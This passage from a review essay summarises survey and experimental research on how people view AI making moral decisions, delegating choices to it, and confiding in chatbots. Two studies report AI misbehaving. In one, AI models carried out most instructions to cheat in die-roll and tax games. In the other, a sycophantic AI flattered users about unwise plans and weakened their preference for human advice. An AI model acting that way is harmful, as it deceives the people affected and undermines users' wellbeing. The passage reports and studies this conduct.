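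The differences by race are larger. Asian adults, whom Pew interviewed only in English, were more likely to say that chatbots help with loneliness (37%) than that they hurt (25%). Among White adults, 16% said they help and 43% said they hurt. Hispanic and Black adults were in between. Kikuchi and colleagues connect the Asian result with this group's greater optimism about AI in general, which fits the idea that a person's attitude to AI shapes their view of each use.

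People describe their own experience in milder terms. Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026) reports a poll of 496 Americans in which 45% said that talking to chatbots had not changed how lonely they felt, 10% said it had helped and 5% said it had made things worse. The other 40% had never used one. Verasight asked about any conversation with a chatbot, while Pew asked about people who seek support from one, so both polls could be right. People who see their friends less because a chatbot is easier may also not notice that they have become lonelier, or may not blame the chatbot.

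## Do people refuse to let AI make moral decisions?

In surveys and scenario studies, most people don't want a machine to make moral decisions, though many will accept its advice. But when people face a hard moral choice of their own, a sizeable minority hand it to an AI, more readily than they would to another person. Part of the difference is that people who judge a decision from outside don't carry the burden of making it.

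### Machines without minds

The claim that people reject machines as moral decision-makers goes back to nine studies from 2018, reported in Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*. Each participant, American or Canadian, read about a decision that would be made by either a human or a machine, but not both, and rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that decider to make such decisions.

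| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same surgery, which succeeds | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

In one study, participants read about an injured boy whose parents couldn't be reached. Surgery could save him from paralysis but had a 5% chance of killing him. Participants found it less acceptable for a machine than for a doctor to decide whether to operate, even when the boy recovered, so fear of a bad result can't fully explain their objection.

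Bigman and Gray trace the gap in acceptability to the belief that machines lack a complete mind. They distinguish agency, the ability to think and plan, from experience, the ability to feel. In the parole study, participants rated a supercomputer 2.73 for agency and 1.20 for experience, and a human committee 3.88 and 3.70. These ratings statistically accounted for part of the gap. In the study of the successful surgery, only the agency ratings accounted for part of it.

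Such an analysis can't show that seeing no mind in the machine causes the refusal. The researchers tested this more directly by playing participants a recording of a machine that either spoke in a flat voice or spoke expressively and said it had emotions. The expressive version raised ratings of the machine's capacity to feel from 1.14 to 1.95, but acceptability barely changed (2.29 and 2.43). Bigman and Gray suspect that a machine with feelings unsettles people, which would cancel any gain in acceptability. The studies also included only decisions with a moral side, so they can't show that people resist machines more in moral matters than elsewhere.

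### Would a smarter machine seem more moral?

If people refuse because machines seem mindless, their view might change as AI becomes more intelligent. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine preregistered studies with 3,895 British participants, which found that people expect a more intelligent AI to be more moral.

In one study, participants read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Both started with very low intelligence and became superhumanly intelligent, OmegaAI through a breakthrough in machine learning and Tom by taking a pill. The researchers told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals. Participants still expected both to understand moral norms better and to care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. They expected a larger rise in moral motivation for OmegaAI (*d*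 = 1.07) than for Tom (*d* = 0.56). Trust in OmegaAI also rose, while trust in Tom did not reliably change.

People can reasonably expect a smarter system to know more about moral norms, but it is riskier to expect it to care about them, since a psychopath can be intelligent. Some AI safety researchers hold that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, a claim known as the orthogonality thesis. Myers and Everett acknowledge that today's more capable models tend to agree more closely with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. If a company left that training out, people might trust its smarter model in the mistaken belief that it cared about moral norms.

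The result fits poorly with the idea that people have a settled view of machines as unfit for morality. But participants rated OmegaAI's character and did not decide whether to let it do anything. In the final study, people expected the breakthrough to make the AI both more trustworthy and more dangerous, so trust did not replace fear.

### Advice and the final say

People are much more willing to take moral advice from a machine than to let it decide. Bigman and Gray asked 100 participants who should decide about the boy's surgery. Four chose the machine, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 64 chose the doctor with a recommendation from the machine. Park and colleagues found a similar pattern in a newer study of everyday dilemmas.

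People also see a moral advantage in AI for some roles, such as upholding settled rules. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, 35% of people considering an AI that upheld such rules mentioned its lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those considering an AI that made the moral decision itself.

Most of these questions don't specify how well the machine decides, and that information can matter a great deal. Bigman and Gray asked another group to choose between the doctor and the machine alone. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% chose the machine. When the machine's rate was 95%, 72% chose it. So most participants' objection depended on the machine's performance, at least in this case. The other 28% chose a doctor whose decisions would fail 20 more times in every hundred, although some may not have believed the figures.

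The effect depended on participants seeing both options together. When each participant rated only one decider, the machine with the 95% record scored 2.63 and a doctor with the 75% record scored 2.94. The difference was borderline statistically significant, but the better record clearly did not help the machine as it had in the direct comparison. Pollsters also usually ask about AI on its own, so polls may overstate how many people would refuse it if they knew what they would lose by refusing.

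### A real decision about other people's children

Participants in the studies described so far were onlookers. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) put 5,639 people in the decision-maker's position in two experiments at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany.

Participants read about two effective charities. If they did nothing, $5 would go to the Against Malaria Foundation, enough for a mosquito net for one child. If they intervened, $7 would go to Helen Keller International instead, enough to give seven children vitamin A. Either donation could save a life, and the researchers made the resulting donation for one participant in ten. The choice resembles the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle in which acting and doing nothing lead to different numbers of deaths.

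Before choosing, participants could delegate the decision, some to an AI and others to another participant, whose own choice would then apply. Anyone who delegated would never learn where the money went. The researchers told participants nothing about how the AI worked. They had trained it on the choices of participants who decided for themselves, so it imitated human decisions.

| Experiment | Delegated to the AI | Delegated to a person |
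|---|---|---|
| First (800 people, mostly students) | 17.0% | 6.8% |
| Second, real donation | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| Second, imagined donation | 25.9% | 20.7% |

The second experiment used representative samples from Germany and the United States. In both experiments, more people delegated the choice to an AI than to a person. When the donation was real, delegation to the AI went up and delegation to a person went down, the opposite of what one would expect if people accepted AI making moral decisions only in theory. Participants who found the choice difficult also delegated more often. In the second experiment, 41.0% of those who called it very difficult delegated, compared with 16.8% of those who called it very easy.

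But at least 70% of participants kept the decision in every condition. The experiments show that people would rather delegate a moral decision to an AI than to a stranger, but not that they prefer the AI's judgement to their own. People might have chosen an ethicist or a doctor over the AI more often than they chose a random participant.

### A convenient belief in the machine

Hüholt and Szech argue that an AI makes it easier to shed responsibility with a clear conscience. People who find the choice between the charities painful may want to avoid it. Passing it to a stranger looks like avoidance, because there is no reason to think the stranger would choose better. But nobody knows how the AI will choose, so they can believe it will choose well, which makes delegating look sensible.

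The reasons people gave fit this account, though the groups were small. In the first experiment, about 68 people delegated to the AI. Of these, 44% (about 30 people) said that it would make a better decision, and 19% (about 13) said that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of the roughly 27 who delegated to a person, 4% (one) said that the person would make a better decision, and 44% (about 12) said that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Nearly all of the AI's extra appeal therefore came from people who said that it would decide better, which they had no information to support.

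The stronger evidence comes from the second experiment, where everyone rated AI's ability to make moral decisions after choosing. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the AI 2.81 if they could delegate a real donation to it and 2.63 if the donation was imagined. Those who could delegate only to a person rated it 2.47, whether or not the donation was real. Since the researchers assigned people to these groups at random, the situation must have changed the ratings, with people thinking more highly of the AI when believing in it was useful to them.

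The shift is small, and even the highest average is below the midpoint of the scale. Part of the shift may occur because a choice between one child for $5 and seven for $7 looks like arithmetic, and people making it for real may think harder about whether a computer could do the sums. Castelo and colleagues found that people rely more on algorithms when a task seems measurable, so a dilemma without numbers, such as whether to tell a dying parent a painful truth, might produce much less delegation.

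People who delegated also felt less responsible, by about 0.76 points on a five-point scale, and by a further 0.24 points when they delegated to the AI. Delegating may relieve the decision-maker but leave the people affected worse off. Hüholt and Szech cite Freisinger and Schneider's study of fictional layoffs, in which the affected employees preferred human decision-makers. In interviews, the main motive for delegating to AI was relief from responsibility.

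### When the delegate can lie for you

In Karlsruhe nobody earned anything by delegating. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied what happens when dishonesty pays. Their 13 experiments, which appeared in *Nature*, began with a simple game. Participants saw the results of ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for every point they reported, so they could make money by reporting a higher number than they had seen. The share of participants who stayed honest depended on how they passed on their wishes:

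- reporting the rolls themselves, 95%
- giving a machine an explicit rule for each number, about 75%
- choosing example data for a machine to learn from, about 50%
- setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15%

With the dial, participants could cheat by asking the machine for profit, without telling it to lie. Those who chose dishonest example data also avoided spelling out the lie. They probably knew what they would get, since people in a separate check mostly predicted correctly how a machine would behave after learning from each set. This resembles the Karlsruhe result, because in both cases vagueness about the machine's behaviour protects the user's self-image.

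In the die game, participants who wrote instructions in ordinary language asked AI agents for no more cheating than they asked of human agents. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, they told AI agents to declare slightly less of the income on average (82.9%) than human agents (85.0%). Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money, while the AI models carried out about 60% to 95%. Those models, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The effect of the dial comes from the users, so better models alone would not remove it.

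After trying the task themselves and delegating it, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. People can therefore use an AI to do something questionable and still prefer not to delegate.

A clear explanation of how the AI decides would remove the vagueness, but people who benefit from that vagueness may not want one. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders with an AI that predicted which borrowers would default. When explanations showed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants overrode it more often. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. People may also avoid explanations to protect their existing views. In *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains* (Hüholt, 2026), most people chose to see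 an explanation of an AI's moral decision, but those who wanted to protect their views asked less often, especially when the AI had disagreed with them.

### Judges and weapons

In court, the person who decides is never the person who bears the consequences. The evidence on AI judges is mostly about attitudes. Dong and colleagues measured fear, for example, and Friis and Riley measured repugnance. Among the non-military decisions that Bigman and Gray studied, parole had the lowest rating for a machine, but the description favoured the humans. Participants read that parole depends partly on a convict's remorse and on victims' emotional testimony, and the description contrasted one supercomputer with a committee of legal experts, mental health experts and members of the community.

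None of these studies tells people that human judges can be inconsistent or biased and then asks whether they would rather face a human or an AI judge. The experiment that Chan and Kurtis registered comes close, because one of the improvements it offers is AI judges that treat different groups more equally than the courts do now. For weapons, the improvement is better protection of civilians. Half of the participants consider an AI that acts alone, and the other half consider one whose every decision a human authorises or can override. The registration contains no results. If opposition is much lower in the group with human oversight, people mainly object to the lack of human control. Anyone who still refuses a supervised AI judge at every level of improvement objects to AI having that role at all.

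Many Americans object to letting AI make lethal decisions both on principle and because they doubt its performance. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a February survey by a Washington think tank on technology policy. 79% of respondents said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, and 75% said that AI was not yet reliable enough to make life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. "Always" suggests a principle, and "not yet" suggests doubts about performance. If the same people answered both questions, at least 54% agreed with both. The survey also found that 49% supported researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, which makes little sense as a refusal on principle unless they wanted the research for defence or as a precaution.

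Agreeing with a statement of principle can also rule out less than it seems to. An officer who is happy for an AI to pick targets, as long as a person approves each strike, could agree with the statement about human control in *Beyond Killer Robots*. The study's other two statements, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms and that their use is morally unacceptable, are harder to reconcile with that view.

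### The role, or the lack of anyone to answer for it

Most people appear to refuse to let AI make the final decision on moral questions, while a smaller group refuses to give it any role. The best estimates of that smaller group's size are the 32% who wanted no machine advice about the surgery and the 28% who chose the doctor with the worse record. Both come from small online samples in 2018, before most people had used a chatbot, and each concerns a single medical case. The group is probably larger for judges and weapons, though the surveys can't show by how much.

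People can want a human to have the last word for reasons other than accountability. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) treat the use of AI in government as a form of delegation, and ask whether people can understand its decisions, reverse the delegation and contest the outcome. A government could in principle provide all of this for an AI parole board, with published reasons and a right of appeal, but people who dislike the idea of a machine weighing remorse would still object. Surveys can't show whether people want accountability or human judgement, because the human with the final say that they offer supplies both. In Eriksson and colleagues' formula for organisational uses of AI, reduced accountability counted for less than half as much as unnaturalness, which suggests that accountability is only part of what people miss.

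Human oversight may also achieve less than people expect. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that in military AI much depends on whether the people who work with the system can exercise appropriate judgement. Hüholt and Szech add that the public wants a person in charge to take responsibility, but that person may welcome the AI as a way to avoid it. A parole officer who approves every recommendation because "the system knows better" would satisfy the 64% who wanted a human to decide on a machine's advice, but the prisoner would be no better off than if the machine had decided alone.

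## Does using AI change what people will hand over?

Eriksson and colleagues found that people who use AI more also accept it more, but it is unclear which comes first. Before the experiment in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that 33% had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Heavy users of AI were about 11 times likelier than others to have done so. The survey can't show whether heavy use led people to confide in AI or whether an earlier liking for AI led to both.

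To tell these apart, researchers have to randomly assign who uses AI and for what, then ask everyone the same question. Several teams have done this, mostly in studies of emotional support. In their experiments, people who talked to an AI about personal matters became more willing to do so again. But the increases were modest, and in other fields, using AI has sometimes made people less willing to use it.

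### Five minutes with a chatbot or a stranger

Across three studies in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), 1,951 participants recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month, then chose whether to tell an AI chatbot or another participant, a stranger. Most chose the AI in each study (75.5%, 69.6% and 63.2%).

Participants' expectations help explain these choices. On a seven-point scale, they expected a human to be on average 0.79 points more supportive than an AI, but also 1.32 points more judgmental. People who chose the AI expected about the same support from both and much less judgment from the AI. People who chose the human expected 2.24 points more support from the human and no difference in judgment. If expectations drive the choice, an experience that corrects them could change it.

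Two of the studies tested this with a five-minute text conversation. The researchers randomly assigned participants to talk to an AI or another participant, regardless of which they had chosen. The AI was GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Human and AI listeners had the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic, and participants knew which they were talking to.

The AI clearly outscored human listeners only among people who had asked for an AI. In that group, those who got an AI were 1.22 points more satisfied than those who got a person, and they found their partner more empathic. Among participants who had wanted a person, those who got an AI were somewhat more satisfied than those who got a person, but they did not find their partner more empathic or enjoy the conversation more. A language model rated the AI's replies in the transcripts equally empathic whether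 or not the participant had wanted an AI, so the difference lay in how people received them. This may partly explain the high ratings of AI in Wenger and colleagues' experiments, where participants rated AI only when they had picked it.

The researchers then asked everyone whether they would choose an AI or a human stranger next time. Of those who had just talked to an AI, 70.1% chose the AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The assigned partner affected this choice whether people had first wanted an AI or a human. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence.

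The gap of about 25 points came mostly from the human conversations. Among participants who talked to a person, 62.2% had chosen the AI beforehand, and that share fell by about 17 points. Among those who talked to an AI, the share rose only about two points from 67.7%. These changes are approximate because the earlier question offered "another participant" and the later one a "human stranger". Many people seem to have feared that a stranger would judge them, then changed their minds after meeting one who didn't. Participants rated their human listener 1.23 points less judgmental than they had expected.

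Participants also rated the AI's emotional support 1.07 points higher than they had predicted. Afterward, those who had wanted a human expected as much support from AI as those who had wanted AI had expected at the start.

### Twenty-eight days of ChatGPT

A choice made minutes after a pleasant conversation may not last, so Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI. The 981 participants used ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to daily prompts on personal topics, daily prompts on non-personal topics, or conversations about anything they liked.

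At the start and end of the study, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with a chatbot, a human or both. The table shows the share who named each.

| Daily conversations | AI, day 1 | AI, day 28 | Human, day 1 | Human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
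| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

The result is more convincing because the non-personal group's preferences hardly changed, even though its members also had to open ChatGPT every day and lived through the same month of AI news. After adjusting for people's first answers, Shi and colleagues found that the odds of choosing AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group.

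In the personal group, the share naming a human fell by 10.3 points, almost as much as the share naming AI rose, although participants could name both. The share naming a human fell less in the open-ended group, and that fall was not reliably different from the change in the non-personal group. Even in the personal group, far more people would still turn to a human than to AI after a month of daily conversations.

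The trial enrolled 2,539 people, but the analysis included only the 981 who kept up with the daily tasks and surveys. Random assignment should have made the groups similar at the start, yet 31.6% of the personal group already favoured AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. With about 330 people in each group, chance would rarely produce so large a gap. Perhaps people who disliked confiding in a chatbot dropped out of the personal group more often. That would not explain why those who stayed moved further towards AI, but those who quit might have moved less.

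The starting preferences also seem to conflict, since most participants in the shorter studies chose AI over a human, while 82.1% in the long trial named a human. This is probably mainly because the long trial did not specify which human, so participants could think of a sister or a therapist, whereas the shorter studies offered a stranger.

Wenger and colleagues also offered strangers as the human option, yet their participants leaned towards humans. Shi and colleagues suggest that people worry more about being judged in a live conversation than when they receive a single written reply. Both teams studied experiences from participants' own lives (Wenger and colleagues in their last experiment), so imaginary stories can't fully explain the difference in results. Worry about judgment is a plausible explanation, given the reasons people gave for choosing AI, but the studies did not test it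 by varying the length of the exchange.

If people have one general attitude to AI, as Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues suggest, a month of agreeable conversations about other subjects might have made confiding in AI a little more acceptable to the non-personal group. It did not, but nearly half of the participants already used ChatGPT at least a few times a week, so the month may have taught them little about AI in general.

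### Confiding by accident

If personal conversations change preferences, it matters how they start. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), Shi, Fang and colleagues argue that people often begin having personal conversations with AI without meaning to. For example, someone asks a chatbot for help with a tense e-mail, complains about the colleague who provoked it, and gets a sympathetic reply. The researchers compare this to a work friendship that begins with a shared task and deepens when one person mentions something private.

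They then argue that because the reply is better than the person expected, the person thinks more highly of AI as a listener and is more likely to turn to it again. Meanwhile, friends may be asleep or busy, and telling them about a problem risks embarrassment. The more someone relies on AI, which is always available, the more effort calling a friend seems to take. Companies can strengthen this tendency by designing chatbots to agree with users, remember them and keep them talking.

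The open-ended group in the 28-day trial supports the idea of drift. Nobody asked these participants to discuss their feelings, and an automated classifier labelled only 9.6% of their conversations as emotional support, compared with 43.1% in the personal group. Yet the share who would choose AI for personal issues rose by 9.5 points, nearly as much as in the personal group. However, these participants had to talk to a chatbot every day, perhaps often with nothing particular to ask, which may have led them to confide more than people do when they use AI for busy work such as e-mail.

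Other evidence for drift is weaker. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis of an online community for people with AI companions, many of whom had not set out to find one. But such a community leaves out people who used AI for e-mails for years and never confided in it. Conversation records from the 28-day trial show that people who shared more problems, and whose chatbot validated their feelings more often, were more likely to choose AI afterwards. These behaviours were not randomly assigned, though, and people already warming to AI may have shared more with it.

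### Flattery, warmth and other people

The effect of using AI may also depend on how the AI behaves. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied AI that affirms whatever the user thinks. For three weeks, most of their 1,364 American participants discussed personal dilemmas with an AI that flattered them, challenged them or stayed neutral, while a control group had no conversations. The researchers chose topics where the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, so that uncritical agreement could do harm.

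Participants in every group still preferred close friends and family to AI for advice. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the flattering AI than with the neutral one. Users of the flattering AI were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70), although they spent about as much time with other people. Both effects are small (*d* of about 0.2), and social satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The difference in advice-seeking appeared early and stayed about the same for three weeks, so there is no sign that it would keep growing.

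Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the lower satisfaction to a comparison between the AI and other people. The neutral group felt 0.56 points less understood by the AI than by other people, while the flattering group felt only 0.13 points less understood. Friends may seem a little worse when a chatbot appears to understand you almost as well as they do. The experiment compared a flattering AI with a neutral one, so it doesn't show that using AI in itself makes human company less satisfying. But when 500 other people tried all three kinds of AI, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one, so a company that follows users' choices may end up offering it.

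Kirk and colleagues varied the AI's warmth instead. They used a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal activity, to make Meta's Llama 3.1 more or less eager to build a relationship with the user. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or British politics. A separate group of 1,506 had only one conversation.

After a month, people who had talked to the warmer versions were 5.8 points more interested in future AI companionship, on a 100-point scale, than those who had talked to the colder ones. People who had discussed personal matters were 7.5 points more interested than those who had discussed politics. Participants at first found the warm AI 11 points more engaging than the cold one, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points. Of all participants, 23% grew more attached to their AI while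 liking it less. The warm AI did not detectably improve participants' emotional or social health.

A month with the warm AI also made participants 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious or have feelings, although most still didn't believe it. A single conversation had no such effect. A product that encourages people to think AI has feelings could weaken their preference for human comfort, even if the AI were no more capable of caring about them.

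### When experience puts people off

In an older line of research, experience with a machine made people less willing to rely on it. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which participants could earn money from accurate forecasts. In one, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done, using details such as test scores and work experience. They chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or a statistical model's, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

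Before choosing whether to rely on the model, some participants watched it make 15 forecasts and saw how far each one was from the truth. Others made 15 forecasts themselves, some did both, and a control group did neither. Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to rely on it than those who hadn't. They also reported less confidence in it, about 2.5 out of 5 compared with 3.0 in the control group.

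The model was more accurate than the participants in all five studies. Of those who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better, and they were still among the least likely to choose it. When people predicted how US states ranked by airline passengers, their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, and seeing the model perform made them less likely to choose it in that task too. Seeing human forecasters make mistakes did not reliably make people less likely to choose human forecasts.

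These results seem to contradict Shi and colleagues', but in both cases people may have been judging the system against their expectations. Participants in the emotional support studies expected rather little from an AI, and it did better. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants may have expected too much. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) gives inflated expectations as one likely reason for the loss of confidence, along with doubts that an algorithm can learn from its mistakes. Confidence matters for newer AI too. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people were more likely to let an AI decide a grammar, travel or visual question when they believed more strongly that it would be right.

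The experiments also differed in what participants could see. Dietvorst and colleagues showed the correct answer after every forecast, so participants could spot every error. People who confide in a chatbot don't see what a wiser listener would have replied, and bad advice about a sister may not cause trouble for months. Experience may therefore build trust fastest in tasks where mistakes are hard to notice, whether or not the AI does them well. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that researchers have also tried to reduce algorithm aversion in other ways, such as giving users some control over the algorithm's output.

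A robot preacher at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto, has let researchers test how people respond to a robot in a role they firmly reserve for humans. The robot, Mindar, looks like the Buddhist deity of mercy and preaches a 25-minute sermon. For *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) paid 398 visitors 1,000 yen (about $8) to complete a survey and let them donate any of it to the temple. Of those who had just heard Mindar, 68% donated, compared with 80% of those who had heard a human preacher.

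The visitors had not been assigned at random, and 39% of Mindar's audience believed in God, compared with 62% of the human preacher's. The difference in donations remained after the researchers allowed for this, but the two preachers also gave different sermons. To deal with both problems, Jackson and colleagues ran an experiment at a Taoist temple in Singapore. A robot preached on some randomly chosen days and a human on others, using the same text. Among the 239 visitors, those who heard the robot donated less, were less willing to hand out flyers, and found the preacher and the temple less credible. The study lasted only two weeks, so a few unusual days could have affected the result.

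In a third study, which some of the researchers describe in Scientific American, Christians read a sermon they believed was written by either a human or a chatbot. The chatbot label again led to weaker religious commitment, so the effect doesn't depend on the novelty of a talking robot.

Jackson and colleagues attribute the results to credibility. Believers trust a preacher who seems to live by the message, for example by giving up money or marriage, and a robot cannot make such sacrifices. In Kyoto, the robot reduced donations mainly among visitors who found human preachers highly credible. A better sermon would not answer their objection, which makes it principle-based. The studies show that worshippers respond worse to a robot than to a person, but the researchers did not ask anyone before and after whether a robot should preach, so the results can't show that hearing one strengthened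 a refusal. The studies also covered a single sermon, and regular attendance might have a different effect.

### How far the shifts reach

The effects on preferences are small to moderate. The largest in the 28-day trial was the 11.6-point rise in the personal group, or about one person in nine changing their answer if nobody moved the other way. Ibrahim and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues found effects of at most a few tenths of a point on a seven-point scale or a few points out of 100. But Kirk and colleagues' full-month groups spent at most about three and a half hours with the AI, and many people talk to chatbots for much longer.

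It is less clear how long the effects last. Shi and colleagues asked their final question on the last day of the trial, after participants had used ChatGPT daily for a month, and they asked about preferences rather than tracking whom people talked to. Only Kirk and colleagues' single-conversation group answered again after a month without the AI, and neither the AI's warmth nor the topic reliably affected its members' interest in AI companionship. A five-minute conversation may therefore affect someone's next choice but not the one they make a month later.

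*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. Those who relied more on AI companionship tended to have less human contact and lower well-being, but the study did not assign anyone to use a companion, so it can't show whether the reliance caused either. About a quarter of those questioned again (108) had stopped using chatbots altogether. Even people who seek out AI companions can therefore stop using them, despite path dependence.

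At least one experiment outside emotional support has found a shift towards AI. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, asked 592 Americans to do two short tasks, some with a chatbot and others on their own, while a control group filled in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could use the chatbot. People who had used it before chose it for 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. Those who had worked alone chose it about as often as the questionnaire group, so using the chatbot must have raised the rate.

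The chatbot's performance did not justify this loyalty. In a related study by the same team, using it made easy tasks take about ten seconds longer, mostly because people had to write a prompt. Yet participants who had used it were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. A hidden timer measured the delay, so they never saw it, whereas the participants who turned against Dietvorst and colleagues' model had seen every error it made.

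People also used the chatbot more than a separate group said they would want to. For five of the simplest tasks in the team's first study, including adding 27 and 56 and a version of the trolley problem, an average of 2.3% of one group said they would want AI's help. When another group did the tasks, between 21% and 54% used it, depending on the task. Some may only have been curious or checking an answer. But if people can't predict whether they will use AI for a sum, saying they would refuse its help with a moral dilemma may not predict much about what they will do either.

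Longer experience with more useful tools seems to have a similar effect. In *DoubleAgents* (2025), organisers' average comfort with letting an AI plan rose from about 5 to about 6.5 out of 7 after they used it to coordinate an event, though they were comfortable with the idea from the start. Similarly, Yu and colleagues mostly used tasks that hardly anyone would keep for humans on principle.

The evidence that experience can overcome an objection comes almost entirely from studies of emotional support. None of these experiments tested whether people still object to an AI judge or an AI priest after several weeks of good experience with one. Wheeler and colleagues, whose respondents rated imagined scenarios, call for studies that follow people through successful and failed delegation to see whether they keep the same limits.

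Such studies will have trouble reaching the people who matter most, because someone who thinks it wrong to confide in a machine is unlikely to volunteer for a month of daily conversations with one. Shi and colleagues' five-minute studies come closest, because they assigned an AI partner to some people who wanted a human. But even those participants had gone ahead knowing that their partner might be a chatbot.

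## Has the public line moved as AI use has spread?

Surveys so far haven't found that the public relaxes its refusals as AI use spreads. Since ChatGPT launched in November 2022, more and more Americans have used AI, while their general opinion of it has become more negative. Where researchers have repeated questions about particular tasks, refusals have mostly held steady or grown. In Shi and colleagues' trial, by contrast, a month of personal conversations with ChatGPT made people more willing to confide in it.

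### Use has grown at every age

Elon University researchers found that in early 2025, 52% of American adults had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, in the past week. By May 2026 the share was 65% (Rainie and Anderson, 2026, *Human Purpose in Peril*). Pew Research Center surveys give lower figures, with 33% using chatbots in 2024 and 49% in February 2026 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*). Pew's earlier question, since reworded, also counted people who had tried a chatbot and given up, so the rise was probably larger than these figures suggest.

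Elon and Pew report similar figures for ChatGPT (43% and 44%) but different ones for Google's Gemini (38% and 24%). Some of Elon's respondents may have counted the AI in Google's other products as Gemini.

In Pew's 2026 survey, 66% of people under 30 used chatbots, compared with 61% of those aged 30 to 49, 42% of those aged 50 to 64, and 23% of those aged 65 and over. Use had risen by at least 11 points in every age group since 2024.

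### Opinion has soured, especially among the young

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned, from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
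|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all of the national rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, when most Americans had not yet used a chatbot. The total has hardly changed since, but only because two age groups moved in opposite directions. Concern rose 13 points among people under 30 and fell 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Some of the rise among people under 30 may come from turnover, since anyone who was 25 or older in 2021 has now left that group.

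Other surveys show opinion of AI worsening at different times. In the Bentley University series reported in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 40% of Americans thought in 2023 that AI did more harm than good. That share fell to 31% by 2025 and rose back to 39% in 2026. Among people under 30, it rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of adults who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share expecting more good than harm fell by only four points, while the share with no answer fell by seven. Much of the rise may therefore come from undecided people making up their minds rather than from optimists changing theirs.

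*AI as We Describe It* (2025), in its review of public attitudes, cites work by Cheng and colleagues, who found that Americans generally, and increasingly, saw AI as warm and competent. People can like a chatbot and still dislike what they think AI is doing to the country.

### Refusals of particular tasks

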